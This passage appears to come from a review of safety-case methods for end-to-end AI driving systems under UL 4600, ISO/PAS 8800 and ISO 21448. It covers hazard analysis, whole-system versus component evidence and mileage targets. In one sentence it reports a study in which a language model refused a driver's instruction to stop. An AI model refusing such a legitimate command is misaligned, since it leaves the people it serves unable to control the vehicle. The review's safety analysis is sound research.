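*UniSTPA* needs perception outputs that a monitor can evaluate, but it does not specify how to test whether the planner uses them. It applies only to end-to-end models that keep explicit interfaces between modules, and it leaves alignment with ISO/PAS 8800 to future work.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides SimLingo by function instead of by internal parts. Its hazard analysis lists five functions: processing camera information, reaching the destination, commenting on the driving scene, aligning its actions and rejecting dangerous instructions. The analysis covers how these could fail in nine situations, such as changing lanes or reversing.

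This analysis led to two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. For example, if a passenger tells the car to reverse towards a pedestrian, the safety case needs evidence that the car refuses. This evidence can come entirely from the car's behaviour in the CARLA simulator.

If the commentary is treated as a function, a wrong commentary counts as a malfunction. But neither pattern requires the commentary to influence the action, and Yu and colleagues leave arguments about explainability to later work. A car could satisfy both patterns even if its stated rationale for every refusal were wrong.

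### Whole-system evidence or component requirements

The standards can be read as requiring no particular kind of evidence, which would let a developer test the whole system and argue from the results. UL 4600's criteria for safety cases and ISO/PAS 8800's project-specific argument both support this reading. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth et al., 2025), by researchers at Warwick and Wayve, applies this approach to Wayve's driving system, which it describes as a single neural network.

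Chen and colleagues divide the safety case by stages of development and by factors such as people, tools and methods, which produces at least 150 smaller cases. The three they present in detail rely on requirements documents, staff qualifications and procedures after deployment, and use no evidence from intermediate outputs. This can support confidence in the development process, but showing that the car brakes for a pedestrian requires other evidence. Chen and colleagues say it is "difficult to rely solely on a standards-based justification" for end-to-end AI.

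Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, also test a complete path, from a spoken command through a language model to the vehicle's controls. They compare their results with ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. Some models took many seconds to respond, and one refused an instruction to stop. Testing the whole system can expose such hazards, but Feakins and colleagues find that the available remedies leave their safety argument incomplete.

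On the opposite reading, the standards assume a system has components with their own requirements, and end-to-end models lack such components. ISO/PAS 8800 applies where developers can allocate safety requirements to AI, and it has sections on deriving those requirements and testing AI components. Much of the earlier work Yu and colleagues cite concerns components with a defined task, such as pedestrian detection at crossings or trajectory prediction in Baidu's Apollo software.

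A single network can still comply. ISO counts a trained model as an AI element, so a developer can treat the entire driving model as the component and give it the requirement "do not hit a pedestrian in the path". Under the clauses described here, the developer does not have to split that requirement between a detection head and a planner.

A component that performs the whole driving task takes a lot of driving to verify. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a SOTIF target. Showing that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million kilometres of representative driving without such an event, and a substantial change to the network may mean collecting much of that evidence again. The developer must also analyse which errors and triggering conditions could lead to a collision. Intermediate outputs can help with that analysis,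 provided the developer has tested how each one relates to the plan.
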